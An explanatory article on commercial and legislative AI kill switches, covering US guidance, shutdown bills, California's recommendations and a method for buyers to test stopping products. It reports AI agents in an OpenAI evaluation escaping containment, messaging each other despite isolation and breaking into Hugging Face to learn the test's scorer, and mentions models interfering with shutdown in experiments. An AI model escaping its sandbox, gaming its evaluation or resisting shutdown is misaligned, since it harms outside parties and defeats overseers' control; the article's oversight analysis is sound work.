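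Mitiga's chief operating officer makes a related criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The guide recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but leaves out the identity layer, such as access tokens and their permissions. This gap matters to a company whose agents run on a supplier's servers, because the login records may be the only ones it controls. The guide does recommend that operators revoke credentials, and it refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

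NIST published ten principles for agent identity eleven days later. The agency calls for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for records that an agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A vendor that claims to meet all ten should therefore have to explain how.

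CISA, the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May. The 30-page document covers the design, deployment and operation of agents, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The agencies advise companies to start with low-risk tasks and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes them as putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This advice supports narrow permissions and tested backups at least as strongly as it supports a kill switch.

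The National Law Review contributor expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That seems likely for laboratories. A court might hesitate to hold a travel company to guidance written mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but it could more easily fault the company for ignoring the May document.

### Shutdown bills in Congress

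Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be covered, the system must also be offered to outside users and earn the company offering it at least $500 million a year. These conditions exclude nearly every company that buys a commercial kill switch.

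Covered companies would have to be able to block users, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, which over 25 days would equal a year's income from the model for a company at the revenue threshold.

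If the department ordered a supplier to take its model offline, every agent a business ran on that model would stop making decisions unless the business had configured a backup.

The bill might not cover the intrusion that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation when they broke out. One of the models was also unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* treats this as an open question. It also reports that Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January.

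Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). His concern about speed is reasonable, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. But the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help even if no official issued an order, because the company could use the switch itself.

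Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch entirely with the companies. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. The Senate hasn't voted on the bill. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His question shows why a law would have to define which systems it covers, as the House bill does.

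A less prominent proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to what security vendors sell. It would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should find their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September but hadn't formally introduced it a week later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

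### California's recommendations

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, he ordered officials and outside experts to study the idea again. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not require any company to install a kill switch.

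The resulting report recommends that developers show that they can shut down their models. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order an immediate shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The order would apply while the company challenged it in court, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations are not binding. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state has no such shutdown power today. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December.

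The recommendations go further on testing than the other texts do. Independent bodies would regularly check that models couldn't resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. But according to the report, a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable. A business that runs a downloaded model itself would therefore still need its own way to stop it.

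### What Straiker's 85% measures

Straiker found that agents exceeded their authority in 85% of successful attacks. That would be 8.5% of all attacks if 10% succeeded, or 76.5% if 90% did. Straiker's launch release gives neither the number of attacks nor the share that succeeded, so a buyer can't work out the rate across all attacks.

Straiker's researchers were trying to make the agents misbehave, so even the share of all attacks wouldn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, a company would also need to know how often real attackers try similar methods and how often its agents go wrong without an attacker.

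The statistic also doesn't measure how well the kill switch works. Straiker could test that by running the same attacks with and without the switch and comparing the harm. The result would depend on the agent's job. In one of Straiker's simulations, an attacker persuaded a medical agent to ignore ventilator readings, and the simulated patient died. Stopping the agent wouldn't have saved the patient unless a nurse or another system had taken over the monitoring.

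### Independent tests

Nobody outside the vendors appears to have published a test of the kill switches from JetStream, Straiker or CrowdStrike. JetStream and Straiker cite no outside test in their launch statements. AIUC's quarterly tests examine how an agent behaves, but they don't show whether a separately purchased kill switch can stop it.

Testing is harder because there is no agreed method. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance. A laboratory that wanted to rank kill switches would first have to decide whether "stopped" means that the model no longer produces output or that every script has ended.

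Endpoint security has a longer tradition of outside testing. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, exposes products to the same malicious websites and files, and publishes how many attacks each product blocked and how many harmless items it blocked by mistake. MITRE, an American nonprofit, imitates the methods of known hacking groups and publishes what each product detected, without declaring a winner. Both approaches would suit agent controls. A laboratory could give each product the same misbehaving agent and publish how long the product took to stop it, which programs kept running afterward, and which harmless agents the product interrupted by mistake.

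Outside tests have weaknesses too. Vendors often pay to take part and can decline, as Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did for MITRE's 2025 round. In 2017 CrowdStrike went to court to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing results for its Falcon software. A judge refused to block them, but when the companies settled in 2019, NSS withdrew the results and said it hadn't configured the product properly. Configuration could matter even more for a kill switch that works only on agents connected to a gateway.

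Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. California's experts suggest that the state could assign auditors instead. Insurers could similarly choose who tests commercial kill switches.

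### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They reached a database that held solutions to the test, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), which relays OpenAI's first account.

METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

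The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Product category | Most it could probably have done | What that would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shortened the intrusion | The credentials that the agents found had to be narrow or short-lived |
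| Detection | Prevented it | Someone had to act on an alert before the break-in |
| Stopping | Shortened it | OpenAI had to know that its agents were attacking |
| Recovery | Helped Hugging Face rebuild afterwards | Clean copies out of the agents' reach |
| Records | Documented it | Logs that the agents couldn't alter |
| Insurance | Paid for some of the loss | A policy that covered it |

Detection looks the most valuable of these controls because OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. But a more secure test environment might have prevented the intrusion without anyone having to notice an alert. Most of the products described here control agents in everyday use and wouldn't have made the test environment more secure.

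A kill switch would have been technically well suited to OpenAI's side of the problem, because the models ran on its own systems and cutting off their output would have stopped them making decisions. But OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, and nobody there had a reason to use a switch before then. OpenAI would also have needed to cut off the whole group, since a product that stops one chosen agent would have left some 699 others working.

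Hugging Face had fewer options because it couldn't switch off agents that weren't its own. It could block connections, replace stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, as it would after a break-in by people.

Giving each of OpenAI's agents an identity wouldn't have prevented the attack, because an agent that uses an exposed credential can act under another identity. Narrower credentials might have limited how far the agents got. METR could hardly have counted the messages later without good records, and comparing the two companies' logs sooner could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery.

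### Do laboratory incidents matter to ordinary businesses?

*Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security executives think these cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced cyber models. The laboratories evaluated agents under conditions that most companies will never create, and in some evaluations they deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards. The number of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack therefore doesn't show how often a company's invoicing agent will misbehave.

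Kristin Lowery of the security-services company Optiv, whom Alspach also interviewed, nevertheless calls the incidents "a repeatable risk pattern". She and the other executives sell help with agent security, but evidence also comes from ordinary companies. PocketOS lost access to its production database while its coding agent was working on a routine task, with no attacker or cyber evaluation involved. Ordinary companies therefore also face the risk that an agent may use access its owner didn't know it had. The executives' fairly mundane advice is that a company should list its agents, what they can reach and who owns them. Lowery says many organisations still can't do this reliably.

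Ordinary businesses can also be harmed by other companies' experiments. Mitiga's chief operating officer counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half reached an outside party, and some took months to come to light. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. The argument suits Mitiga's business, but the delays matter because a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left to search in either case.

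### A test a buyer can run

Without independent results, buyers have to test the product themselves. They should use made-up data and test accounts, so that a failed stop does no damage. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that responds to customers' security incidents, recommends first listing the keys, service accounts and delegation tokens in use, and then deciding what the company can isolate without breaking its live systems.

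**Share of agents covered.** The vendor can easily count the agents connected to its switch, but the buyer also needs the total, including shadow agents. Two separate searches can give an estimate. In an invented company, discovery software finds 180 agents and a search of login records finds 120, with 100 on both lists. The second search therefore found 100 of the first search's 180 agents, or 56%. If it found the same share of all agents, the total is:

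```
180 × 120 / 100 = 216
```

The two lists contain 200 different agents, so about 16 are probably missing from both. If the switch covers 150 agents, its coverage is 69%, or 83% if the buyer counts only the agents that the discovery software found. The real coverage may be lower than 69%, because an agent that is hard to find by one method is often hard to find by the other.

A buyer can test how quickly a kill switch works by giving a test agent a harmless forbidden task, such as ordering from a fake shop, and measuring the time from the first forbidden order to the last one the shop receives. The control panel may show "stopped" long before that last order. Some drills should take place at night and without warning. Twenty successful stops in a row are limited evidence of reliability, because a switch that fails 14% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of achieving them.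 For 60 in a row, the same one-in-twenty chance corresponds to a failure rate of about 5%.

Before each drill, the test agent has a valid token and starts two sub-agents and a script. An hour after the stop, the buyer checks what still works and whether anything has restarted. Some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory experiments, so the buyer should also confirm that the agent can't change the switch's settings.

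**Wrongful stops.** The buyer runs the target alongside ten agents that should not stop, some of which share its machine or template, and counts how many stop with it. Without this test, a product that stops everything could score very well on the first three measures. If the product can act automatically, the buyer also needs its false-alarm rate during ordinary work. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

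To test whether the product's log is complete, the buyer has the test agents carry out 500 known actions and looks for each one in the log. The fake shop's records are a better reference than the agent's account of what it did.

Twenty drills might produce these results:

| Measure | Invented result | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 150 of about 216 (69%) | Nearly a third would be out of reach in an emergency |
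| Time to stop | Half within 4 minutes, slowest 3 hours | The slowest drill was at night, when nobody on duty could approve a stop |
| Surviving sub-agents | 6 of 40 (15%) | The product doesn't always know which agent started which |
| Surviving scripts | 20 of 20 | The switch blocks the model but doesn't end programs |
| Tokens still valid after an hour | 3 of 20 | One system doesn't check for revoked tokens |
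| Innocent agents stopped | 4 of 200 (2%) | All four shared a template with the target |
| Actions in the log | 460 of 500 (92%) | The log misses about one action in twelve |
| Actions logged under the right agent | 430 of 500 (86%) | A further 30 actions appear under the wrong name |

Some of these faults are the buyer's responsibility. The vendor can't put an authorised person on the night shift, and the buyer may have to fix the system that accepts revoked tokens. Because the scripts kept running, the buyer also has reason to ask the vendor when its switch will stop programs too, and to get the date in the contract.

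The buyer should repeat the drills after changing the model, adding a tool or installing a major update. It should read the licence before starting the drills, because some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results. A buyer that negotiates permission to share its results would help other customers, who now have little evidence beyond the vendors' own claims.
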